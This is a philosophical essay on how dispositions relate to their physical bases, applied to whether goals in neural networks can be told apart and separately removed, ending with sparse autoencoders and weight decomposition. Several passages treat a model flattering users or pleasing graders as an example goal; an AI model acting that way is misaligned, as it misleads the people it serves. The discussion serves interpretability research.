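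Stephen Mumford held that a disposition and a basis are different kinds of property, but that each instance of the disposition is identical with an instance of the basis. On this view, a copper rod's thermal conductivity is its having free electrons, and a diamond's is something else. Thermal and electrical conductivity remain distinct kinds of property because their instances don't all coincide. In the copper rod they do coincide, so its thermal and electrical conductivity are one instance. Whether a network has a particular goal is a question about one object, but Mumford's view keeps the dispositions apart only when one compares many objects.

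Identifying instances also has odd consequences for causes. McKitrick, adapting an example from Stephen Yablo, describes a 21-pound package on a crude scale that signals only when a package weighs more than 20 pounds. If the package's weighing 21 pounds is the same instance as its weighing more than 20, then it is also the same instance as its weighing less than 30, and its weighing less than 30 pounds made the scale signal. Yet we could not infer that other packages under 30 pounds would do the same.

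If a copper wire completes a circuit and lights a lamp, then on Mumford's view the wire's thermal conductivity lit the lamp. Yet a diamond wire, which would conduct heat much better, would not light it. Mumford could reply that only the property instance causes anything, and that "thermal conductivity" is a poor label for it when the effect is a lamp lighting. But then the explanation depends on which label we use, and the instance alone doesn't account for that.

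Elizabeth Prior objected in 1985 that it is unclear what an instance belonging to two properties at once would be. Barton and colleagues add that a glass's disposition to break or crack has two parts, a disposition to break and a disposition to crack, yet all three dispositions have the same basis. If each disposition were identical with its basis, the three could not be related as whole and parts.

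Prior held that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some property that plays a certain role. To be electrically conductive is to have some property that makes current flow when there is a voltage, and to be thermally conductive is to have some property that makes heat flow when there is a difference in temperature. Free electrons fill both roles in copper, but the dispositions remain two, just as the offices of mayor and judge remain two when one woman holds both. The view also fits diamond and cold aluminium, where other properties fill the roles.

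On this view, dispositions may cause nothing. If free electrons are enough to make the current flow, the property of having some property that makes it flow seems to add nothing to the cause. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted this conclusion as their third thesis. McKitrick rejects the principle behind it, that a sufficient cause excludes any other property from being a cause, and Jonathan Schaffer has argued that events routinely have more than one sufficient cause. Even if they are right, the second-order view separates the dispositions only by their roles, so anyone who wants to change one conductivity and keep the other still has to look at what fills those roles.

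### A finer description of the basis

An identity theorist can do better than accept that copper has only one conductivity. "Free electrons" is a coarse description, and the formulas for σ and κ show that the two conductivities depend on different facts about those electrons. Both depend on the electrons' number, mass and time between collisions, but only σ depends on their charge and only κ on their heat capacity.

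If the electrons had half their charge and nothing else in the formulas changed, σ would fall to a quarter of its value and κ would stay the same. So electrical conductivity might be identical with one collection of properties and thermal conductivity with another that overlaps it. In that case the two dispositions have different bases, and the argument from a shared basis does not apply.

McKitrick's answer to the swamping argument supports this kind of reply. She argues that if an object can have a property and still lack a disposition, that property is not the whole basis of the disposition. Metallic vanadium dioxide has mobile electrons that transport little heat. Having mobile electrons is therefore only part of the basis of copper's thermal conductivity, which also includes the way the electrons move.

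The reply succeeds for copper because physics supplies the finer description, but physics may not always supply one. In *The Material Mind*, Max Kistler describes four dispositions that an object has because of its electric charge. The object experiences a force in an electric field, attracts objects of opposite charge, is deflected by a magnetic field if it moves, and acts as a small magnet if it travels in a circle. The charge *q* appears in the formula for every one of these effects, and no finer property underlies some of them and not others. Kistler argues that the charge cannot be identical with all four dispositions, because they differ from one another, or with just one, because it is no more closely connected with that one than with the rest.

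He also denies that charge is the combination of the four. A single property explains why nothing has one of these dispositions without the others, and a mere combination would not. Physicists could also have known only three of them and then discovered the fourth, which would have been a discovery about charge, not a change in what they meant by it. So there is one property, and it makes true four different descriptions of what it disposes an object to do.

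An identity theorist could still say that charge is a single multi-track disposition, one with several pairs of stimulus and manifestation. This is reasonable for charge, but it would be less useful for a network, where an observer wants to know whether a tendency to please users and a tendency to write working code are two things or one. If all tendencies with a common basis were tracks of one disposition, a network in which every weight contributed to every tendency would have a single disposition, and "this model is sycophantic" would describe one track of it.

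### Three grades of sharing

In the examples so far, the dispositions share their bases to different degrees. In the strongest case, a single property, such as charge, is the basis of both dispositions. An object then cannot lose one disposition and keep the other, although something outside the object may mask one of them.

In a weaker case, the dispositions depend on *different properties of the same parts*, as the two conductivities of copper depend on different properties of the same electrons. A change to the parts may affect both dispositions or only one, depending on which properties it alters. Barton and colleagues make a related distinction between the material basis of a disposition, which is a thing, and its categorical basis, which is a quality or set of qualities of that thing. The whole of an ordinary glass may be the material basis of both its fragility and its electrical resistivity,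 even though the two dispositions have different categorical bases.

In the weakest case, the dispositions have bases in separate parts of the same object. A pencil with a rubber tip is disposed to leave marks because of its graphite and to remove them because of its rubber. Cutting off the tip leaves the graphite unchanged.

Superposed features are mostly like copper's electrical and thermal conductivities. In the three-colour example, a unit's response to each colour is a different combination of the same two weights, and some changes to the weights alter its response to green but not to red. The responses are therefore different properties of the same two weights.

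The analogy is imperfect, though, because the properties of the weights are less independent. In the formulas for copper, one can vary the electrons' charge and heat capacity separately. With three colours and two weights, any two responses determine the third, and a similar limit applies whenever a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. So features in superposition can have different bases, but those bases cannot all be adjusted independently.

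Whether two dispositions share a single basis depends on whether some part or aspect of the object's state explains one and not the other. Such aspects exist in the colour example but, so far as anyone knows, not in the case of charge. One might object that the unit's two weights together form a single property, its particular setting, which supports all three responses as charge supports its four dispositions. But any object has a total state that supports everything it does. If that were enough, copper's two conductivities and the pencil's two uses would also depend on a single property, and the distinction between the grades would disappear.

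Some features in a network may share a basis as completely as the dispositions of charge do. When two features always occurred together in training and dimensions were scarce, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues represented only their sum. Both features then had a single direction, no part of which belonged to either one alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues found something close to this in the early layers they examined, where agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones had almost the same direction.

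A goal-disposition involves many features and layers, so two goals could share their bases in different ways at different points in the network. They might depend on the same representation of what the user wants, on different combinations of the same weights when the network turns that representation into a plan, and on separate weights when it chooses words. There may therefore be no single answer to whether two goals have the same basis in the whole network, even if there is a clear answer for each layer.

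### What tells two dispositions apart

Two dispositions with the same basis can still differ in their stimuli and manifestations. Barton and colleagues first consider the proposal that dispositions are identical if and only if the same events trigger them and the same events manifest them. They test it on an arrangement of dominoes in which pushing the first topples two others that stand side by side, and either of these is enough to topple a fourth. One disposition to topple the fourth domino runs through the left domino and another through the right one. Both may have the same trigger and the same result, but removing the left domino destroys only one of them.

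So two dispositions that look like one from outside can also be distinct because their bases differ. Under their preferred rule, dispositions are identical if and only if they have the same basis and every event that triggers one into a certain manifestation also triggers the other into the same manifestation. By this rule, copper's two conductivities are distinct even if they have exactly the same basis, since applying a voltage and heating one end are different events.

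This gives the argument from a shared basis the support it lacked. We count two dispositions because an object responds differently to different conditions, which is a fact about the object and not about how people describe it. The copper block under its diamond film is an example, since the film interferes with one response and not the other. An identity theorist may still insist that these are two responses of one property, but that disagreement is about the word "disposition", since both sides can accept that the copper responds in two distinct ways.

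The same rule has an awkward consequence if any difference in manifestation makes a new disposition. In a row of three dominoes, pushing the first makes the last fall, makes the last two fall, makes all three fall, and makes the first and the last fall, so the row would have at least four dispositions to respond to a single push. Barton and colleagues avoid this by taking the smallest sufficient event as the trigger and everything it causes through the basis as the manifestation, which reduces the four dispositions to one. In this version, dispositions with the same basis and the same smallest triggers are always the same disposition.

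Applied to a language model, this version counts some tendencies that people usually list separately as one. Suppose a model responds to a user's mistaken correction by apologising, adopting the wrong answer and praising the user's attention to detail. If the same feature of the prompt triggers all three responses through the same weights, the model has one disposition with a complicated manifestation. If some prompts would produce the apology without the wrong answer, it has at least two. Likewise, two goals with a common basis are distinct only if the network would act differently on one than on the other in some possible situation. Pleasing the user and pleasing a grader differ in this way, so Shapira and colleagues could test for them by changing who would see the answer.

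### What is lost if only stimulus and manifestation differ

Two goals that differed only in this way would still be different goals, but the difference might not tell us which of them produced an action, although people usually expect it to. When we explain an action by one goal rather than another, we normally mean that the first goal produced it. With copper, we can tell which disposition is at work because a voltage triggers one and heat triggers the other. But a single prompt can be a stimulus for two goals at once, and a single reply can serve both. Suppose a model praises a poem, and the praise would both please the poet and end the conversation quickly. If the model has both goals, and exactly the same property of its weights supports them, then the prompt and the network's internal workings may not determine which goal produced the praise.

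Even then, naming the disposition would explain a little. Kistler points out that saying a glass broke because it was fragile rules out some other explanations, such as a mine under the spot where it fell. Similarly, saying that a model praised the poem because it is disposed to please would place the cause in the model rather than in, for example, an instruction to be kind. It would also support predictions about other poems and other users. But if the goal of ending conversations has exactly the same basis, citing that goal places the cause in the same weights.

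If one property supports both goals, it is also impossible to change the network so that it loses one goal and keeps the other. At most, someone can block one of the property's manifestations from outside, as the diamond film does for copper. If the goals depend on different properties of the same weights, one can in principle be changed without the other, within the limits that superposition sets. Goals that share one property therefore lack both things that *functional discreteness* requires of a state: that it can be active on an occasion by itself, and that a system can gain or lose it by itself.

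## The argument that shared storage leaves no particular belief or goal

The best-known argument that shared weights leave no room for particular beliefs or desires comes from the philosophy of psychology. In the 1980s, connectionist psychologists were modelling human memory and reasoning with artificial neural networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if this work succeeded with networks of a certain kind, people would turn out to have no beliefs. They focused on beliefs but held that the argument extends to desires. If it does, it also counts against the idea that a network has one goal among others.

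The argument has four steps:

1. As people ordinarily understand them, beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have meaning and cause behaviour.
2. In networks of the relevant kind no state is like this, because each weight helps to store many propositions.
3. So if human memory works like such a network, nothing in a person is a belief or a desire in the ordinary sense.
4. The mismatch is so great that we should conclude that there are no beliefs, and not merely that we were wrong about what beliefs are like.

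### Henry, Alice and the inspector

Ramsey and colleagues call the claim about ordinary understanding *propositional modularity*. In this understanding, beliefs and desires have content that a sentence can express, and they have their effects because of that content. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then learns that it has snowed there, will typically expect the train to be late. People also treat beliefs as discrete. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Nobody could have this belief without many others about keys and refrigerators, but given those others, people find it natural that this one should come or go while the rest stay.

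Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds the qualification that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also loses the beliefs that he has unplugged something and that callers cannot reach him. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, goes further and denies that ordinary beliefs are basically discrete, although he allows them some discreteness. A fair test of whether a belief or goal is separate can therefore require only that unrelated things stay the same when it is lost. A model that loses the goal of pleasing its users should also stop looking for signs of their displeasure, but it should still be able to name the capital of Peru.

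People also treat desires as discrete when they explain single actions. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, whom she expects to find there. Either desire alone could have led her to go, but people assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did. Perhaps she went to see her assistant and the desire to send e-mail played no part, or the other way round.

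Ramsey and colleagues use Inspector Clouseau to make the same point about reasoning. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have inferred this from what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both.

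Alice's case extends the argument from beliefs to goals. It raises the same question as the case of the model whose praise of a poem would both please the poet and end the conversation.

Some older theories of memory make such questions easy to answer. In a *semantic network* (a diagram of labelled nodes and links, not a neural network), each stored proposition has its own node. Deleting the node removes only that proposition, and a search of the diagram may end without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

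### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that meet three conditions. The network spreads its information widely, so that no one can find where it stores a particular proposition. No hidden unit has a straightforward meaning. Its designers offer it as a rival to psychological theories such as the semantic network, not as an account of how the brain carries out the operations that such a theory describes.

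Ramsey, Stich and Garon built a small network to illustrate the argument. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input sentence is coded as eight binary digits for an animal and eight for a feature, so "dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on 16 sentences, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

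The network thoroughly mixes its information about different sentences. The code for "have fur" switches on exactly the input units that the codes for "have fins" and "have gills" together switch on, so the network uses the same weights to accept "cats have fur" as it does to reject "cats have fins" and "cats have gills". Every judgement involves many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to many other judgements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition played a part in a judgement.

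They then trained a second network, B, in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus "fish have eggs". Networks A and B differed in many places, and no difference corresponded to the extra proposition, whereas in a semantic network one could point to the node that accounted for the difference.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Training a new network on 17 sentences shows how much two separately trained networks can differ, but not whether a proposition can be added by itself. To test that, the three would have had to look for the smallest change to Network A that makes it accept "fish have eggs" without changing its other answers, and they did not.

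They also concluded from the two networks that "believes that dogs have fur" would not pick out a scientific kind, because indefinitely many networks could store "dogs have fur" and these would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. This matters less here, because whether one network has a particular goal does not depend on how other networks store it. It would matter to a developer who had located a goal in one model and hoped to find it in the same place in the next.

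### The conditional conclusion

Ramsey and colleagues claim only that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs. They take no position on whether it does. Critics had objected that Network A is a toy and that the method would never extend to the hundreds of thousands of things a person knows. They had also pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark, whereas the network would need extensive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that if the critics were right, human memory would not work like these networks, but the conditional would still be true. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can also use the conditional to argue that human memory does not work like these networks.

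The "if" part is less speculative for a language model, which is a neural network with shared weights. But a language model may not meet the condition that its parts have no straightforward meaning. Some of the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet have a straightforward meaning, although they are not single units. In 1990 nobody had the tools to look for such features in a network of that size.

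### Three places where a belief might be

Ramsey and colleagues also answered critics who thought that the network did contain discrete beliefs. One group suggested that it might store them in a hidden code. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over its memory, where nobody could find it by looking, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument against such a code in networks, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their case, but they thought the critics had to show that it was likely and not merely possible. Researchers now have methods that search a network's weights for separate components, so they can investigate this question in ways they could not in 1990.

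Other critics identified beliefs with activation patterns. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. Each sentence has its own point. But people keep their beliefs when they are not using them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they may not have thought of it until now. A network has at most one activation pattern at a time, and none for a sentence that is not its current input.

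The third proposal, which the paper credits to Ned Block and Frank Jackson, identifies a belief with the network's *disposition* to produce an activation pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, whatever the network's current input. They object that the dispositions cannot be active separately. If the same weights support the dispositions to respond one way to "the hotel is closed" and another way to "the train no longer runs", they see no sense in saying that one of these dispositions contributed to a conclusion and the other did not.

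This is the most important exchange for goals, since a goal-disposition also rests on weights. The objection seems to overlook that the last two proposals can be combined. Dispositions last, while activation patterns can occur on one occasion and not on another. Egan sees no reason to give the same account of lasting beliefs and of beliefs at work in a particular episode. She suggests explaining lasting beliefs by the network's connection strengths and learning history, and beliefs at work in an episode by its current activations. One could then say that a lasting belief is active when its manifestation is a step toward a conclusion or an action.

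Network A is too simple to test this idea. It takes in a sentence and gives a verdict, but unlike Clouseau, it never recalls one fact to infer another. In a network with many layers, a feature may become active early and affect later layers, while another feature that the same weights could have produced stays inactive. The two dispositions would share their weights, but there would still be a fact about which one was operating.

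### From shared weights to separate states

The most doubtful step is from "each weight is shared" to "no state is separate". Egan points out that a network with no discrete part for a proposition may still have a state that represents it and causes things. Ruling this out would require showing that only a discrete part can be a cause, and she finds no argument for that in the 1990 paper. She notes that geneticists say a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene probably has no special significance in biochemistry.

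The step can be tested on a very small network. Suppose the network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and receives each sentence as a pair of numbers. It multiplies the first number by *a* and the second by *b*, then adds the results. An output of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false".

| Sentence | Input | *a* = 1/3, *b* = 1/3 | *a* = 2/3, *b* = −1/3 | *a* = −1/3, *b* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
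| Fish have fins | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first pair of weights, the network accepts both sentences, and both weights contribute to both answers. Yet switching to the second pair removes only the belief about dogs, and switching to the third removes only the belief about fish. The answer about dogs depends on *a* + 2*b*, and the answer about fish depends on 2*a* + *b*. These are two properties of the same two weights, and either can change while the other stays the same.

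It also makes sense here to say that one belief is idle. The network gives the same answer about dogs with the first pair of weights as with the third, so accepting the sentence about fish makes no difference to that answer.

The difficulty begins when there are more sentences than weights. If the network receives "cats have paws" as (1, 1), its output is *a* + *b*, which is always a third of the sum of the other two outputs. No change to the weights can then alter only one of the three outputs. The three colours that shared two dimensions had the same problem. So separate change is impossible in this example because there are too few weights, not merely because the sentences share them.

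Network A seems to have enough parameters for one to remove each belief separately. If each hidden and output unit has a bias, it has 73 weights and biases. Many of them have the same effect, because the code switches the input units on and off in pairs, but 29 independent quantities still affect its 16 answers. This count does not prove that one could remove each belief separately, because that depends on the trained values, but it gives no reason to think that one couldn't.

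Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged the same step by considering which representations are causally active. They took the 1990 argument to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Defenders of the 1990 argument replied that the network's separately active features were not truly distributed, and that its distributed features were not truly separate. The example with two weights seems to avoid this dilemma, since *a* + 2*b* is spread over every weight in the network and can still change by itself.

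A more serious objection to the example is that, whatever a network does, one can define a state as "having weights that produce this answer" and call that state discrete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), which discusses what deep neural networks compute and represent, warns about moves of this sort. What a structure represents depends on which algorithm the system carries out, and loose rules for matching the algorithm's steps to the system's parts may allow too many claims about representation. The quantity *a* + 2*b* is open to this objection because it is just the network's answer to one question.

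A belief affects the answers to more than one question. Someone who stops believing that dogs have fur will also change their mind about whether dogs can shed hair on a sofa. It would be reasonable to count a state as a particular belief if a single change to it altered all the related answers together and left unrelated ones alone. This test does not apply to Network A, because each of its propositions corresponds to a single input. The test suits goals better, because a goal-disposition by definition appears across many different situations.

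### Which desire took Alice to the office

Andy Clark responded to the 1990 argument in *Radical Ascent* (1991). He called storage "superpositional" when the same units and weights help to store many patterns, which does not require more features than dimensions. According to Stich's published reply, *Do True Believers Exist*, Clark accepted that shared storage is thoroughly mixed but denied that this makes it senseless to ask which belief caused an action. On Clark's account, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So only the belief about the crash was a cause, and one can say this without finding a separate state for either belief.

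Clark also denied that people ordinarily think of beliefs as discrete inner states, although he agreed that an individual belief must be able to cause things. He thought having beliefs also requires grasping the concepts involved and having a conscious mental life. So even if his test works for people, passing it would not by itself show that a language model has beliefs.

Stich replied that the test gives the wrong result when there is more than one route to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then imply that the belief he used was not a cause. Likewise, if Alice went to see her assistant but would otherwise have gone to send e-mail, the test implies that her desire to see the assistant did not cause her to go.

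The objection succeeds against this test, but the objection does not depend on how beliefs are stored. The test would fail in the same way for a semantic network with a node for every belief. It also fails for objects without beliefs. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first throw caused the breakage, even though the second stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. The first throw is the cause because a series of events led from it to the breakage.

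Stich's own description of Clouseau suggests what the corresponding events are for beliefs. He says that without the belief about the train, the belief about the hotel might have been "recovered from long term memory", so in the actual case Clouseau did not recover it. A network with shared weights could likewise recover a belief on one occasion and not on another, and the difference would appear in its activations.

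Suppose that a model represents "this reply will please the user" and "this reply will end the conversation" as two directions in one of its layers, and that activity along either direction makes praise more likely. If only the first direction is active when the model praises a poem, then the goal of pleasing the user produced the praise, even if the same weights compute both directions and the second would have become active without the first. A researcher could check this by suppressing the first direction while keeping the second inactive, so that the second could not produce the praise instead. If the praise disappeared, the goal of pleasing the user had produced it.

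But if the model had a single direction for both outcomes, the question would have no answer. Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion would then hold for that pair of goals, but not necessarily for every pair that shares weights.

### Whether ordinary talk assumes anything about storage

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that any kind of storage conflicts with people's ordinary understanding of beliefs. Egan accepts that people regard beliefs and desires as inner causes of behaviour, but she argues that they have no view about how those causes are realised. Children competently attribute beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they know or assume anything about the mind's internal organisation. Egan thinks that only something fantastic would refute the ordinary view, such as the discovery that most human beings were robots remotely controlled by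 Martians. The robots' behaviour would not come from their own beliefs and desires.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents a similar point as a dilemma. If propositional modularity means only that some mechanism produces states that behave like separate beliefs, people may well be committed to it, but the discovery of shared storage does not refute it. If it means that the mechanism itself consists of separate meaningful parts, shared storage could refute it, but there is no good evidence that people believe this.

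These replies defend the ordinary idea of belief, but they are less useful to anyone who wants to change a network. Egan is right that Henry's family can say he has forgotten where the keys are without a theory of storage. But a developer who wants to remove a model's goal of flattering users needs to know whether some change to the weights would remove it and leave other behaviour as it was, and people's assumptions about beliefs cannot settle that.

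Egan also discusses an argument by Martin Davies that bears on goals. Someone who grasps the concept of a bachelor infers that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and makes the same inference about Elmer. Davies holds that a single inner state must explain both inferences, and that networks with distributed representations typically lack such a state. The connectionist Paul Smolensky described a network that represents coffee by a slightly different pattern depending on whether it is in a cup, in a jar or with sugar. The patterns are similar, but no part is common to all of them. Egan answers that people have no opinion about what grasping a concept involves internally.

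Some version of Davies's demand seems reasonable for a goal, however. If a model flattered people through a hundred unrelated habits, each with its own cause, then "it has the goal of pleasing users" would summarise its past behaviour but would be a poor basis for predicting what it does in new situations. For that, one would want the hundred responses to have something in common inside the network. A family of similar patterns, like the one for coffee, might be enough if later layers respond to all of them in a similar way.

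Van Gelder, in *Not The Mind's New Science*, offers the most radical version of the reply. He thinks that Ramsey and colleagues successfully defended the claim that distributed networks contain no discrete beliefs, but he denies that beliefs are inner states at all. Gilbert Ryle had treated a belief as a varied collection of dispositions to behave, and Daniel Dennett had treated it as an abstract state that an observer attributes to a whole system in order to predict what it will do. If either of them is right, the absence of discrete states in a network is evidence against the view that beliefs are discrete inner states, but not against the existence of beliefs.

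A goal-disposition fits this view well. It is defined by what a network tends to do, and shared weights cannot show that a network lacks such a tendency. But the view makes it hard to say which desire took Alice to the office, because both fit her behaviour equally well. Egan objects that when people say "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health", they mean "because" in the same sense as when they say that a fire started because of an overloaded electrical system. If she is right, van Gelder keeps beliefs and goals but gives up their role as causes, and someone who asks why a model praised a poem usually wants to know the cause.

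### From a mistaken theory to no beliefs

People could be wrong to regard beliefs as discrete and still have beliefs. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that their planets did not exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues say the difference is whether anything in the new theory resembles the old entity closely enough for us to identify the two, and they admit that this is a judgement call. They judge that nothing in a network like A resembles a belief closely enough.

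Smolensky compared the relation between connectionist and older theories of the mind to that between quantum and classical mechanics, where the newer theory is deeper and more accurate and the older one is wrong in detail. Ramsey and colleagues note that the move to quantum mechanics may not have eliminated anything that classical physicists believed in. They prefer a comparison with caloric, a fluid that scientists once identified with heat and later abandoned. The argument works only if beliefs are like caloric. If they are like the objects of classical mechanics, the success of connectionism would show only that descriptions of them are approximate.

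Stich had already drawn an eliminativist conclusion from Smolensky's work in a short commentary, *From connectionism to eliminativism*, but he later lost confidence in that inference. In his answer to Clark, he considers the theory that a word like "belief" refers to whatever fits almost everything people say about beliefs. If that is right, a few mistakes in what people say are enough to show that beliefs do not exist, and by the same standard hardly anything in current science exists either. William Lycan's rival theory is that "belief" refers to some natural kind that people have only dimly grasped, however many mistakes they make about it. It is then hard to see why phlogiston does not exist, since we could say that it was oxygen all along and that chemists were wrong about its properties.

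In 1990 the three thought that the correct theory lay somewhere between these two. A year later, Stich thought that no theory was correct for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" was probably neither true nor false. The same doubt would apply to the claim that a network with shared weights has no goals. It would not apply to the claim that two of the network's goals depend on a single direction, which one could test by looking for a change to the network that affects one goal but not the other.

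## Whether separate components can be recovered from shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues left open the possibility that a network stores its beliefs in a hidden code, which would let someone erase one belief without losing the others. Researchers now look for such codes with sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's activations into features, and with weight decomposition, which divides its weights into components that sum to the original weights. Both methods have found parts with recognisable functions, but different runs of the same method often divide one network differently, so it is unclear whether these parts belong to the network or are products of the method.

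### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

A sparse autoencoder learns only from activations. In the version that Templeton and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, the first layer (the encoder) takes a list of activations *x* and computes a strength for every feature:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*).

The second layer (the decoder) rebuilds the activations. It has one direction *dᵢ* for each feature, and it adds these up in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant *c*:

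*x̂* = *c* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)*dᵢ*.

Training adjusts *eᵢ*, *bᵢ*, *dᵢ* and *c* to reduce the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)‖*dᵢ*‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to 0 on any one input, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The penalty includes the length of *dᵢ* because training could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

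A recovered feature is therefore a direction in activation space, together with a rule for calculating how strongly it is present. Training does not give the feature a meaning. Templeton and colleagues interpreted each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it was strongest. To check whether the concept was reliably present when the feature was active, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the match from 0 to 3.

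Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% of it may belong to no recovered feature. Some features concerned sycophancy, deception and power-seeking, but the team warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. A feature that activates when a text describes a flatterer may be unrelated to the model's own tendency to flatter.

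The penalty on activity also affects which features training produces. Suppose a layer represents red as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a red square has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for red and one for square incurs a penalty of 2λ to reconstruct this exactly. A single feature for red squares, with a direction of length √2, gives the same reconstruction for about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with enough features can therefore lower its loss by replacing "red" with separate features for red squares, red circles and red triangles, even if the network itself only ever combines colour and shape. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

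### Why activations answer only half the question

A standing goal has to last between inputs, which activations don't do. An autoencoder's decoder directions do last, but they belong to the autoencoder rather than the network it describes. The network itself has lasting weights that produce activity along a direction on some inputs, and others that respond to that activity. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that finding a feature does not reveal which weights create, use or transform it.

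Two models could have the same feature and opposite tendencies. Suppose both represent "this reply will please the user" along the same direction in the same layer, but the later weights make pleasing replies more likely in one model and less likely in the other. An autoencoder trained on that layer might find identical features in both models, although only one is disposed to please. The difference is in the weights, so a method for finding the basis of a goal has to divide up the weights as well as the activations.

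### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers. A component is another list of the same length, and the components add up, number by number, to the network's weights. In their example, many neurons in several layers may help a network store the fact that the sky is blue, but they contend that a single component, spread over all those places, implements it. Changing the weights along that component would change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while subtracting the component would leave the output on other inputs unchanged.

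They make three demands of a decomposition:

- *Faithfulness*: the components sum to the weights of the original network.
- *Minimality*: on any one input, as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output.
- *Simplicity*: each component involves as little computation as possible.

Each requirement rules out a trivial answer. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component, and without minimality, every weight could be its own component. Without faithfulness, the components could belong to a different network that gives the same outputs.

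The two-weight network that accepts "dogs have fur" and "fish have fins" shows how the demands work together. Its weights are (1/3, 1/3), and both contribute to both answers. They can nonetheless be divided as follows:

| | Weights | Output for "dogs have fur" (1, 2) | Output for "fish have fins" (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | (1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 1 |
| First component | (−1/3, 2/3) | 1 | 0 |
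| Second component | (2/3, −1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The components add up to the network, and each sentence needs only one of them. Dividing the network into (1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3) would also be faithful, but then both sentences would need both components, so minimality favours the division in the table. Each belief has its own component even though neither weight belongs to just one belief. This is the sort of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought their critics had to find.

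With only two weights, a third sentence such as "cats have paws" cannot have a component that the other two sentences don't use, so the number of weights limits how many functions a decomposition can separate.

Braun and colleagues' method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, trains the components with one loss for each demand. The first loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. For the second, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, then trains the ones that contribute most to reproduce that output by themselves. The third penalises components that read from or write to many directions, or that span many layers.

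They tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, and reported that it found those mechanisms with a small error. The first was the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, where the method found one component for each input feature. This case is easy because each feature in that model already has its own column of weights. In the three-colour network, for instance, the red component is the column (1, 0) with zeros everywhere else.

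The second was the 50-neuron network that seemed, because of an unintended mixture in its task, to compute 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) makes it less certain that the network really used these mechanisms. The third network spread similar functions over more than one layer. The components also spanned the layers, which an autoencoder trained on a single layer could not have shown.

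### From toy models to a language model

Each component in this first method is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a great deal of computation. The group's next paper, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), uses smaller units called *subcomponents*. Each belongs to one table of weights, reads a single direction from the activations that enter the table, and writes a single direction into those that leave it. An auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* on each input as a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. The output should stay the same whichever random numbers are drawn.

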